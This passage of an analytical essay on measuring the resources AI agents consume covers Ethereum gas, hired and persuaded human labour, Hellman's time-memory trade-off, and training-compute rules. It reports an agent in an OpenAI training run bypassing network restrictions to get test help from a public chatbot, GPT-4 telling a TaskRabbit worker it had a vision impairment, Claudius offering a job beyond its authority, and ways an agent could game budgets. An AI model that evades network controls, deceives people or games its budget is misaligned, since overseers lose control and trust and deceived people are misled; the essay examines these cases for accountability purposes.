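In Microsoft's own test, the average cost per run fell from $0.068 without any controls to $0.014 with them, and the number of runs that finished within the limit rose from 18 of 27 to 26 of 27. The test was small and included no comparison with an ordinary limit on a key. Microsoft acknowledges that the system controls spending but can't tell whether an answer is correct.

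The run identifier helps only where the principal's own software handles the calls. If the delivery agent calls Fugu, TokenOps can charge that call to the right run, but it can't detect or stop the calls that Fugu makes to other models. Doing so would require sending the budget with the request.

### A budget that travels with the call

Ethereum has a budget of this kind. It is a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, and it also runs programs called contracts. Many computers repeat each program's steps to check the result, so a program that never stopped would tie up all of them. There is no general way to tell whether a program will stop, so Ethereum charges for every step, using a unit called gas. In the original price list, an addition cost 3 gas and storing a new 32-byte value cost 20,000.

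Whoever starts a program sets a limit on its gas and pays for what it uses. When one contract calls another, it forwards part of its remaining gas, and the second contract can forward part of that to a third. Since 2016, the calling contract has had to keep at least one sixty-fourth of its remaining gas so that it can still act when the call ends.

Suppose a user allows 700,000 units of gas and contract A uses 60,000, which leaves 640,000. A forwards 200,000 to contract B and keeps 440,000. B uses 50,000 and forwards 100,000 to contract C, which runs out before it finishes. Ethereum then undoes C's changes to the ledger but doesn't return the gas that C used. B uses another 10,000 and stops, and its remaining 40,000 go back to A, which now has 480,000. The three contracts have used 220,000 units, and this total is correct even if A's code doesn't mention C.

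Ethereum's computers deduct the charge for each step before they carry it out, so a call can't overrun its allowance. This works because every computer running the program applies the same price list and stops if there isn't enough gas for the next step. Ye and Tan's monitor couldn't guarantee that a call would stay within its allowance, because it could measure a model call's size only when the call ended.

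But gas covers only computation on the blockchain. A contract can't query a website or a language model, because the computers running the contract might receive different answers and would then disagree about the ledger. Instead, somebody outside the blockchain obtains the answer and sends it in. This source is called an oracle, as in Turing's paper, and the gas pays for receiving, storing and perhaps checking the answer.

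The two factors of RSA-250 fit in 104 bytes. At the original prices, sending them to a contract and storing them would have used roughly 110,000 units of gas. The charge would have been the same whether the sender had spent 2,700 core-years finding the factors or had copied them from the published paper. An oracle may charge a fee, but the fee doesn't measure the work either.

A travelling budget for AI agents would have the same limit. A caller can already set the maximum length of a model's answer, which is a simple allowance for one call. To extend the allowance to further calls, the provider would have to subtract its own work and pass only the remainder to any model it calls. Companies that agreed to do this could keep a reliable record among themselves, but the record would stop wherever one of them used a service that hadn't joined.

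### An outside model with no bill

An agent may also reach an outside model that its principal believes it can't reach. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, in Business Standard, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and got an answer to a test question from a public chatbot. It then sent the chatbot 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task. OpenAI wrote that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

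An account based on that assumption would have recorded no use of outside models by the agent. Checking the company's bills would not have corrected this if the chatbot was free. A key or run identifier would not have helped either, because the agent didn't use the company's usual route to a model. If the chatbot had supplied the answer to the task, the agent's score would have included another system's work.

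The entry for outside models therefore needs evidence even when it is zero. Network traffic records are one source, if they cover every connection, not just the approved ones. OpenAI got an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. An accountant should charge such a run for everything it used until it stopped.

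## Charging for work done by people

Work done by people leaves less of a record than work done by models. A model provider reports a token count with each reply, but a dispatcher who answers an agent's email rarely reports how long she spent on it, and many people who help never send a bill.

An agent can get human work in several ways. It can pay someone, as the delivery agent paid its freelance dispatcher. It can ask somebody its principal already employs, whose salary the firm owes either way. It can find volunteers, who help for nothing and know what they are helping with. It can also persuade people who would otherwise have refused, perhaps by deceiving them about who is asking or why. The five boundary rules treat these people as follows:

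| Rule | Paid by the agent | Employed by the principal | Volunteers | Persuaded or deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | only the text exchanged | only the text exchanged | only the text exchanged | only the text exchanged |
| Payment | the fee | nothing, apart from overtime | nothing | nothing, unless the agent also pays them |
| Request | hours worked | hours worked | hours worked | hours worked, if the agent asked |
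| Control | hours, if the agent can direct the work | hours, if the firm lets the agent give orders | usually nothing | usually nothing |
| Dependence | hours that improved the result, plus training | the same | the same | the same |

The payment rule gives an agent a reason to prefer help that costs nothing extra. If the delivery agent takes up a salaried dispatcher's whole morning, it is charged nothing, even though her other work goes undone.

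The request rule counts that morning, but it can miss deception. An agent can get drivers to change their routes by posting a false report of a closed road, without asking anyone to do anything. A principal could cover such cases by counting as a request any message meant to make someone act, although the purpose of a message can be hard to prove.

### The worker who solved a CAPTCHA

The best-known case of an AI hiring a person dates from 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment.

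ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a later report that includes a log of the run, shows how much the testers contributed. They set the goal of getting an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, and they told the model to hire a human to create it. They also supplied the TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and described each page in text.

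The worker created the account, but logging in required another CAPTCHA. The model planned to delegate this to a copy of itself. The researcher deleted that plan and wrote instead that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and the model asked him only after that change. ARC allowed such help because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond what the models could do alone. Overall, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was ineffective at acquiring resources autonomously.

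The log also shows that a bill can differ greatly from the work done. The worker billed one hour, though he reported that the account was ready 16 minutes after his first message. The total was $28.64 before a 10% tip. He then solved two CAPTCHAs without billing any more time. He solved the first before he asked about the robot, so the lie could only have helped with the second, which expired before the model could submit his answer.

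Under the payment rule, the charge is $28.64 plus the tip. The request rule would count roughly half an hour of the worker's time. It should also count the time of the researcher, who was carrying out the model's commands. The chat alone lasted just over an hour, so the testers may have put in more time than the worker.

### A shop with human staff

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested whether an agent could run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, built the hardware and software and kept the shelves stocked. In the first phase, Anthropic gave the agent, nicknamed Claudius, an email tool for requesting physical help. Anthropic told it that Andon Labs charged an hourly fee for physical labour but answered questions for free. The payment rule would therefore cover an hour of restocking but not an hour spent advising the agent on prices.

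In the second phase, an employee claimed to have seen people taking items without paying. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating a wage of $10 an hour. Claudius backed off when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic had withheld a payment interface so that the agent had to check with a human before every purchase. But an agent can offer someone a job without a payment interface. If the employee had accepted and started work, the shop would have owed wages before a meter recorded any payment. A budget for human work therefore has to reserve the money when the agent makes the offer, just as a system can reserve tokens before a model call.

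The shop lost money in the first phase but had few weeks with a negative profit margin in the second. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support". People delivered goods, filled shelves and got the agents out of trouble. For instance, an employee stopped them from signing a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law prohibits. Anthropic doesn't state whether its profit figures include the cost of all this help, so the figures don't show whether the shop would have made money after paying for it.

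Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs later opened a shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Once they are on the payroll, giving them another task doesn't raise the wage bill, so a dollar meter on one of Luna's runs would record their extra work as free, though an hours meter would still count it.

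### Websites where agents hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents search for people, post tasks and pay for the work. Its founder claims 500,000 users and $20,000 of monthly revenue within two weeks in *RentAHuman*, a page published by Y Combinator, which invested in the company. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives a later figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups, which also comes from the platform. Sign-ups count people who have offered to work, most of whom may never have been hired through the site.

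Independent counts of the jobs are much smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303. One listing can seek hundreds of people, and the 12,049 "total bounties" advertised on the homepage exactly match the number of worker places in those listings. Requesters appear to have filled 295 places, or 2.4%. The paper at one point calls these 295 filled or partly filled listings, but 168 of the 303 listings were still open, and its breakdown makes sense only for places.

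Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker. Of all 303 listings, 99 were posted by or through software, but a person can use the same channels. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore don't claim that autonomous agents posted all 99, and they add that agents may have posted others through an ordinary browser.

A larger count in May suggests the same. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Two rival sites were almost empty. Of the 981 listings, 531 were marked "cancelled". Removing promotional posts and offers of services left 779, and 72 of these named an agent or bot as the requester. Users or the platform supplied those labels.

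Neither study had data on whether anyone got paid, so these counts don't show how often, if at all, agents hired people through the site. The TaskRabbit log and Andon Labs' two employees are better evidence that an agent can take part in hiring someone, though in both cases an organisation had set up the accounts or taken on the legal duties of an employer.

Listings also understate the work a task involves. Workers spend unpaid time finding tasks and waiting for replies. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the 779 listings required a photograph as proof and 19% required work, availability or evidence on separate occasions. In Mehta and Deshkumar's study, one author followed an Instagram page for a listing and submitted a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. The payment rule would record nothing for that request, even though the requester got what the listing asked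 for.

The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers had a similar experience over two days. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes an agent that offered him $110 to deliver flowers and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He later took a taxi to collect flyers for another job, but they weren't ready. He earned nothing, and according to The Decoder, every task was advertising for AI start-ups.

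### Influence as a resource

An agent that can persuade people to help may not need to pay them. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totaling 18,978 text conversations. The last experiment measured donations of real money.

The researchers recruited participants online, paid them about £12 an hour and gave them a £1 bonus. Each participant then had a conversation with one of the following:

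- Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to explain what a donation to the charity Save the Children would achieve
- one of 18 professional fundraisers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity
- an AI that discussed a neutral topic, as a control.

Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of ten minutes, and participants then chose how much of the £1 to donate.

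In the June version of the paper, Claude raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.4 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence has a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 15.1 pence. The claim that the AI was nearly three times as effective is less certain, because the fundraisers' effect could plausibly have been from zero to 12.8 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 in September, typically four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect.

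This influence took very little computation. In the study's political conversations, the AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply. Five replies of that length come to about 2,000 tokens, or 4 cents of output at Claude Opus 5.5's list price. The model also has to process the conversation again before each reply, but 2 million tokens would still be enough for a few hundred such conversations. At ten minutes each, 300 conversations would take 50 hours of other people's time. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour, so ten minutes with one of them cost about £23.

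Capping the agent's own tokens does limit persuasion somewhat. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the message length and writing speed of competitive debaters, it was no longer more persuasive than they were. Those conversations were about political opinions, so the same limit might have a different effect on donations.

The donation experiment also differs greatly from getting somebody to do a job. Participants were already in a paid study, they could lose at most £1, and the cause was a well-known charity. Professionals may be harder to persuade. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an agent that pressured a software maintainer to approve its code, and the maintainer refused. The time somebody spends considering and refusing a request still belongs in the agent's account, because the agent caused that work.

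Money that an agent raises needs a separate rule. If a $100 budget limits spending minus income, an agent that persuades people to give it $500 can spend $600. A principal who wants to limit what the agent can bring about should therefore cap its total spending, regardless of where the money comes from. The same applies when the agent earns money from sales, as in a shop like Claudius's.

### Wages, hours and brain operations

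Wages are the right charge for controlling costs, but they are a poor measure of how much work an agent got done. In the persuasion study, fundraisers paid £140 an hour shifted political opinions by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale. Debaters, whose base rate was £30, shifted them by 8.3 points. Members of the public who had done well in a persuasion tournament earned £24 and shifted them by 7.2 points. Bonuses complicate the comparison, but a wage-based charge would count an hour of a fundraiser's work as nearly five times an hour of a debater's, even though the fundraisers had a slightly smaller effect.

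A wage-based limit also loosens when labour is cheap, just as a dollar limit does when a provider cuts its prices. A given sum buys two and a half times as many hours at the $10 an hour that Claudius offered as at $25, so an agent can get more work out of the same limit by finding people willing to accept less.

Measuring people's work in hours counts unpaid help and doesn't depend on anyone's rate of pay. But invoices can overstate the hours, as when the TaskRabbit worker billed one hour for 16 minutes of work.

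Converting human work into computation would put people and machines on one scale. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, discusses estimates that range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so one hour of a person's work would be worth

3,600 × 10¹³ = 3.6 × 10¹⁶ operations

at the low end and 3.6 × 10²⁰ at the high end.

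A model with 10 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. If the delivery agent runs on such a model, one hour of a dispatcher's time would equal between 1.8 million and 18 billion tokens. The low figure is 90% of the agent's budget of 2 million tokens and the high figure is 9,000 times the budget, so the agent's total would depend more on the choice of estimate than on anything the agent did.

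Better neuroscience could narrow the range of estimates, but converting a person's time into operations would still measure the wrong thing. Somebody who checked the factors of RSA-250 by hand, taking three seconds over each of the 15,625 single-digit products, would spend 13 hours on the multiplication alone. Even at the low estimate, that time converts to 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, while a processor core needs about 156,000 cycles for the same products. But a depot manager may recall in a second that a loading bay floods when it rains, which no amount of computation could work out from the addresses.

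An accountant could instead estimate how much computation a machine would need to do the same job. This is closer to what a principal wants to know, but it works only for jobs that a machine can do, and the estimate changes with every new model. Hours and money are better units because people can record them directly, without a theory of the brain or a forecast of what the next model can do.

### The dispatchers and the depot manager

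Suppose the delivery agent hires three freelance dispatchers instead of one, for two hours each at $25 an hour. It also asks a depot manager about loading times, and she spends half an hour answering after her shift, without pay. The entry for people depends on the unit:

| Charge | Dispatchers | Depot manager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid | $150 | $0 | $150 |
| Hours worked | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
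| Money, with unpaid time at $25 an hour | $150 | $12.50 | $162.50 |
| Operations, low estimate | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Operations, high estimate | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10²¹ |

The firm's accountant should enter $150 and 6.5 hours in separate columns. The $12.50 is a notional charge, like the assumed price of a free service. It is useful only if the firm wants a dollar limit to discourage the use of unpaid help.

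The agent's budget covers tokens and machine-hours, so none of this human work counts against it. Under the request rule the work belongs to the agent, but without a limit on human hours the agent could hire or persuade any number of people. If the firm had set a limit of six human hours, the dispatchers would have used them all, and the gateway should have stopped the agent from contacting the manager. With a limit of $150 and no limit on hours, the manager's help would have been within budget.

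## Charging for work done earlier

The delivery agent's ledger still omits the 50 machine-hours it took to compute the firm's table of driving times, because another team did that work the month before. The agent can now look up in a fraction of a second what took that team days to compute.

### Hellman's tables

Code-breakers have studied this kind of store for decades. Suppose a cipher has *N* = 10¹² possible keys, and an attacker knows that every message begins with the same standard text. Trying the keys one by one takes up to 10¹² steps per message. The attacker could instead encrypt the standard text under every key in advance and store the results in a table. Finding a key would then take about one step, but the table would need 10¹² entries.

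Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, found a method between these extremes. The attacker prepares as follows:

1. Choose a key at random, encrypt the standard text under it, and trim the result to the length of a key. This gives a second key.
2. Do the same with the second key, and continue until there is a chain of 10,000 keys. Store only the first and the last.
3. Build 10,000 chains like this to make one table.
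4. Build 10,000 tables, each with a slightly different way of trimming.

The preparation takes 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 = 10¹² steps, as many as trying every key once. The attacker stores only 10⁸ entries, because they discard the middle of every chain.

When a message arrives, the attacker trims its encrypted opening to get the key that would follow the unknown one in a chain. The attacker extends the chain from there until it reaches a stored last key, then returns to the start of that chain and runs forward to the key just before the one obtained by trimming. This takes about 10,000 steps per table, or 10⁸ for all of them.

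In general, with *m* chains of length *t* in each of *t* tables, the memory is *M* = *mt*, the time is *T* = *t*², and the preparation covers *mt*² = *N* keys. Multiplying these out gives

*TM*² = *t*² × *m*²*t*² = (*mt*²)² = *N*²

With *N* = 10¹², one solution is *T* = *M* = 10⁸. Ten times as much memory would cut the time by a factor of 100, to 10⁶ steps.

The method sometimes fails, because chains that reach the same key merge and repeat the same keys from then on. Hellman estimated that 10,000 tables would contain about 55% of the keys, so an attacker who wants to miss fewer has to prepare more tables. In a small trial with 1,024 keys, his 20 tables covered 81.3%.

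Hellman leaves the preparation out of the attack's running time because it can happen "at the cryptanalyst's leisure", but he checks that it is affordable. He designed a machine with $3.6 million of parts to break DES, then a US standard cipher with about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. It would prepare for 1.1 years and then find 100 keys a day. Over five years of full use, the parts would cost about $25 per key found, compared with an estimated $5,000 per key found by trying every possibility.

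That $25 is an amortised charge, which gives each use a share of the cost of making the store. A marginal charge covers only the cost of using the store now, which is close to zero once the machine and its tables exist. A full charge assigns the whole cost to a single use. An owner who wanted just one key would have spent $3.6 million on it, and trying every key would have been much better. The amortised charge depends on demand. If the machine had one problem a day instead of 100, each key would cost about $2,500.

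### Counting an attacker's preparation

Standard definitions of security use the marginal charge. Under these definitions, for instance, a cipher has a security level of 2¹²⁸ if every program likely to break it takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps to run. Bernstein and Lange (2013) point out in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* that this counts the computation needed to run an attack but not the computation needed to find it.

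One of Bernstein and Lange's examples is P-256, a widely used system for digital signatures and key exchange. The usual attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attacker who has prepared a database of roughly 2⁸⁵ entries needs only about 2⁸⁶ steps, four trillion times fewer. But preparing the database takes about 2¹⁷⁰ steps, four trillion times more than the usual attack, so it would save work overall only if the attacker had more than about four trillion keys to break. They stress that users have nothing to worry about. The problem is that the definition makes P-256 appear much weaker than it is.

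Cryptographers often add the length of the attacker's program to its running time, so that a complete table of answers stored in the program is counted. This doesn't solve the problem with P-256, because the database's length is about the same as the attack's running time, and their sum is still far below 2¹²⁸. Length can also greatly understate the preparation involved. Bernstein and Lange describe an attack on AES, the successor to DES, that works better when the program includes the right 192-bit string. Its chance of success is still tiny, but much higher than such a quick attack should have. Finding the string would take around 2³¹⁷ hash computations by the best known methods, but including it would add only 24 bytes to the program.

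Bernstein and Lange recommend requiring that somebody could actually construct the attack, and multiplying the time an attack takes by the area of the chip it needs, including the area that holds stored data. Under this measure, preparation no longer helps against P-256, because an attacker could fill a chip of the same size with processors and compute the answer from scratch just as quickly. In *Another look at non-uniformity*, Koblitz and Menezes (2013) also object to definitions that allow unlimited preparation without counting it, calling them unnatural and undesirable for judging practical security.

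Charging for area works at this scale because the stored data would take up nearly the whole machine. But a table of driving times might fit in a small part of a disk the firm already owns, so the charge for storage would be almost zero. Whoever measures the agent's resources therefore has to count the work of preparing the table.

### Logical depth

If nobody recorded the preparation, we might try to infer from the stored object how much computation it took. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure of this kind called logical depth. An object is deep if it shows signs of having come from a long computation.

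The definition in Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, imagines a standard computer running a program typed at random. *P*(*x*) is the probability that the computer outputs *x* and stops, and *P*ₜ(*x*) is the probability that it does so within *t* steps. Then *x* is *t* deep with *b* bits of confidence if

*P*ₜ(*x*) / *P*(*x*) < 2⁻ᵇ

With *b* = 20, this means quick programs account for less than a millionth of the probability of getting *x*. A million zeros are shallow, because a short, fast program prints them. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because no program for them is much shorter than one that copies them out. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because the only known short programs for them are slow, but nobody has proved that they are deep.

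Two properties make depth a suitable measure of stored work. A quick process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, so an object can be deep only if a long computation went into it. Copying also adds almost no depth, so a thousand copies of the distance table contain hardly more work than one.

But depth measures the quickest plausible history of an object, which may not be its real one. The two factors of RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years to find, yet they are probably shallow, because somebody could have picked two large primes and multiplied them in a moment, as whoever set the challenge presumably did. A table that a badly written program computed in 400 hours may be only 10 hours deep.

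Logical depth can also lie in the relation between two files. Bennett's example combines a deep string with random bits, and the result also looks random. The random bits and the result are each shallow alone, but anyone who has both can recover the deep string at once. An accountant who examined an agent's files separately would miss this depth. No general method can calculate depth exactly, because it depends on which programs eventually stop. Logical depth therefore explains what a store contains, but a firm that wants a figure for the work that went into the store has to keep records from when it was made.

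### Thinking before the question arrives

Language models can prepare much as Hellman's attacker does. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models work on background material before seeing the question. They split mathematics problems into a context and a question. In one context, two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The question is how many starting pile sizes, up to 2,024 counters, allow the second player to always win.

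The model first receives only the context. The researchers tell it to draw inferences, guess what the question might be and write down anything useful. For the game, it could work out that the second player wins whenever the pile size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. Once the question arrives, the model can use its notes and only has to count such piles, of which there are 809.

On two sets of problems, preparation cut the tokens needed at question time to reach the same accuracy by a factor of about five. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on school mathematics and 18% on competition problems. But OpenAI's o1 improved little, and on the school problems, models allowed many tokens at question time did slightly better without preparation. Preparation helped more when the question was easy to predict from the context. In a trial on software changes, it cut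 the tokens needed at question time by at most a factor of 1.5.

These reductions leave out the preparation. To include it, Lin and colleagues asked several questions about each context and divided the preparation among them. They counted each token at question time as ten tokens of preparation, because a fast answer can cost about ten times as much to serve as one that can wait. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, but with few questions the savings didn't make up for the preparation.

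That weight makes a large difference. In an invented example, a question takes 1,000 tokens without preparation and 200 with it, and preparing the context takes 20,000. These numbers reproduce both the fivefold and the 2.5-fold savings.

| Questions per context | Tokens per question, with a share of the preparation | Weighted cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 20,200 | 22,000 |
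| 10 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 400 | 2,200 |

With ten questions, preparing lowers the weighted cost by a factor of 2.5, but the model processes more than twice as many tokens as it would have otherwise. Preparing saves tokens overall only after 25 questions. A principal who pays less for slow, overnight processing should use the weighted cost, but one who wants to limit computation should use the unweighted token count.

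### Saved notes, saved programs and cached input

An agent that keeps notes between runs can prepare for its own later work. Suppose the delivery agent finishes Monday's plan with 800,000 tokens left and spends 700,000 of them on notes about parking and one-way streets. On Tuesday it needs only 500,000 tokens. The notes don't get around the budget, because the tokens spent on them were counted on Monday. Charging them to Tuesday's run as well would count them twice.

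The gap appears when the agent prepares between runs. Lin and colleagues had this in mind, since their models work when they would otherwise be idle. If the firm's budget covers only the work done from an instruction until the agent stops, the agent could spend all night on notes without using any of the budget. The firm therefore has to give preparation between runs its own budget or charge it to the next run.

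Notes can build up even if the firm charges all the work behind them to the agent's budget. After 30 nights at 700,000 tokens each, they would hold the results of 21 million tokens of work, more than ten times the agent's limit for one run. The firm may want this from a route planner. But a principal who uses the budget to limit what one run can bring about must also limit the notes, either by clearing them or by deciding which of them a run may read.

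If the agent spends 50,000 tokens writing a routing program and saves it, later runs can start the program with a command of a few dozen tokens. Each run avoids working out the method again but still has to do the calculation, which a meter on the machine records. If the agent saves a table of results instead, later runs avoid both the calculation and the work of finding a method.

When a model processes a text, it computes intermediate results for every token, and the provider can store them for a while. If another request begins with the same text, the model reuses the results, and the provider usually charges less for this cached input.

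Suppose the agent includes the firm's 100,000-token route manual in each of 40 requests to Claude Opus 5.5. At the list price of $4 per million input tokens, sending the manual costs $16. If cached input cost a tenth of the normal price, and storing it cost nothing extra, the first request would cost $0.40 and the other 39 would cost $0.04 each, for a total of $1.96. A token meter that ignored caching would count 4 million tokens either way, twice the agent's whole budget, even though with caching the model does most of the work on the manual only once. The price is a better guide to computation here than the token count. A principal who budgets in tokens can give cached tokens a lower weight, but shouldn't leave them out, because the model still does some work each time it uses them.

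### The work stored in a model

The largest store of earlier work that a typical agent uses is its own model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and every later run uses them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training text, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²³ operations. The delivery agent's 1.2 million tokens take 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations on a model of that size, so counting all of the training would add nearly 40 million times the run's own computation.

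An amortised charge depends on how many runs the model serves. If it serves a billion runs like this one, each run's share of the training is about 4% of the run's own computation. If it serves a million, the share is nearly 40 times the run's own computation. The firm has no way of knowing which is closer. It can leave training out when it compares runs on the same model, since the share is the same for each. Training can matter when it compares different models, because a smaller model may use fewer operations per run as a result of its developer using more computation to train it.

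Some laws impose duties on developers whose models took more than a certain amount of computation or money to train, so lawmakers have had to decide what counts as training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules for what to count. Its first principle is to include all the technical work that a developer performs or pays for on the way to the final system, even work that turned out to be unnecessary.

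They are most concerned about distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model may need little training of its own, so a narrow count understates the computation behind it. In their example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly on the outputs of its more powerful R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the training of R1.

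Casper and colleagues' second principle exempts resources that were already free and open to everyone. Records of how people made these resources are often inconsistent, and the resources give no developer an advantage because anyone can use them. But a developer could abuse the exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it as a free resource. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to count anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, perhaps within six months.

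They also want separate limits for cost and computation, with the duties applying once a developer crosses either one. Text written by people costs a lot but uses no computation, while text written by a model is cheap but uses a lot of computation. If there were only one limit, a developer could stay below it by choosing the kind of text that adds less to that total. Each limit also serves as a check on the other, since the price of an outside service is on the invoice even if the computation behind it is unknown. Their other principles exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, allow reasonable estimates, require an itemised report, and call for regular updates.

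The EU's AI Act bases its main limit on computation alone, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. Under Recital 111, this total includes any activity intended to improve the model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The Commission published guidelines on these rules in July 2025. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, they aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission's summary gives a lower figure, 10²³ operations, as part of the test for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

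| | Casper and colleagues | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Data made by a model | Count it, including the training of a teacher model | The Act counts synthetic data; the Commission's draft guidelines also counted teacher models |
| Building on an existing model | Exempt it if it was already open, except perhaps the developer's own recent releases | A company that modifies a model may become its provider if the change took more than a third of the original training computation |
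| Work that only reduces risk | Exempt it | The Act counts work intended to improve capabilities |
| Estimates | Allow them, with an itemised report | Allow them, from chip use or from the model's design |
| Unit | Separate limits for cost and computation | Computation |

Casper and colleagues compared their principles with the Commission's draft, not with the July text. They supported the draft's treatment of teacher models but criticised exclusions in the draft and in an earlier industry brief. If a developer may leave out repeated calculations or abandoned branches of a project, for example, much of the work may not be counted.

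The one-third figure in the table comes from WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which describes it as an indicative criterion. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a company that modifies another developer's model has duties only for its modification. A budget for agents could use a similar rule and charge a run only for what it adds to an existing store. It would then need a running total, because ten additions of 30% would each fall below the one-third threshold.

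The guidelines also allow counting before the work is complete. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* describes the annex's two estimation methods, which are tracking chip use and calculating the operations from the model's architecture. Orrick notes that a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, so part of the count may be a forecast. Amortised charges for an agent also require forecasting, since they depend on future uses.

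### Marginal, amortised and full charges

Suppose the delivery firm replaces its old table of driving times with a larger table of distances. Computing it takes 400 machine-hours, and the firm expects to use it for 20 runs before the roads change too much. If *W* is the work of making a store, *u* is the cost of using it once and *n* is the number of runs it serves, then

marginal charge = *u*
amortised charge = *u* + *W*/*n*
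full charge = *u* + *W*

A lookup takes so little time that *u* is about zero.

| Charge | One run | All 20 runs together |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | about 0 machine-hours | about 0 |
| Amortised | 20 machine-hours | 400 |
| Full | 400 machine-hours | 8,000 |

The agent's limit is one machine-hour, so it can use the table only under the marginal charge. Only the amortised charge adds up to the work actually done. The marginal charge leaves out all 400 hours unless the team that made the table had its own budget, and the full charge counts each of those hours 20 times.

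The amortised charge is accurate only if the estimate of *n* is. If the firm stops using the table after five runs, it has charged 100 hours and has to write off the other 300. An agent could also manipulate the number of runs. If it made 180 pointless runs, each with a single lookup, it would raise *n* to 200 and reduce the charge for every run to two hours. Charging each run by its share of lookups would prevent this, but the firm would also have to count lookups.

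To control costs once the table exists, the firm should use the marginal charge to decide whether to run the agent again, because another run doesn't change the machine time already spent on the table. Before making the table, it should look at the amortised charge. If each run could compute the distances it needs in 8 machine-hours, 20 runs would take 160 machine-hours, so a table that takes 400 isn't worth making unless the firm needs the answers quickly. The table would have to serve more than 50 runs to save machine time.

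Researchers who give every agent the same stored materials need to charge only for lookups. An agent that brings its own store needs a separate entry, because its score may reflect months of preparation that the other agents didn't have.

The choice is hardest for a principal who wants to limit what an agent can bring about. Under the marginal charge, a run limited to one machine-hour can use results that would have taken it 8 hours to compute. The full charge is closer to what the store makes possible, but it would rule out every run if it applied to everything, including the model's weights. A workable compromise is to decide in advance which stores the agent may read, then apply only the marginal charge to those and the full charge to anything that the agent or its subagents prepared for the task outside a budget. That includes anything the agent published and then downloaded, for the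 same reason that Casper and colleagues would count a developer's own recent releases.

If another team made the distance table for general use, the delivery firm can therefore count it as about zero toward the agent's limit and record 20 machine-hours in a separate column for its cost accounts. If the agent had a subagent build the table on an idle server the night before, all 400 machine-hours count toward the limit, and the agent has used 400 times what it was allowed before planning any routes.

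## Charging for computation that the surroundings do for the agent

The team that made the table of driving times meant other people to use it. But an agent can also get work out of machines that their owners set up for something else, or leave a job running on them after the agent itself stops. The agent gets no bill for this work and often makes no recognizable request for it.

### Parasitic computing

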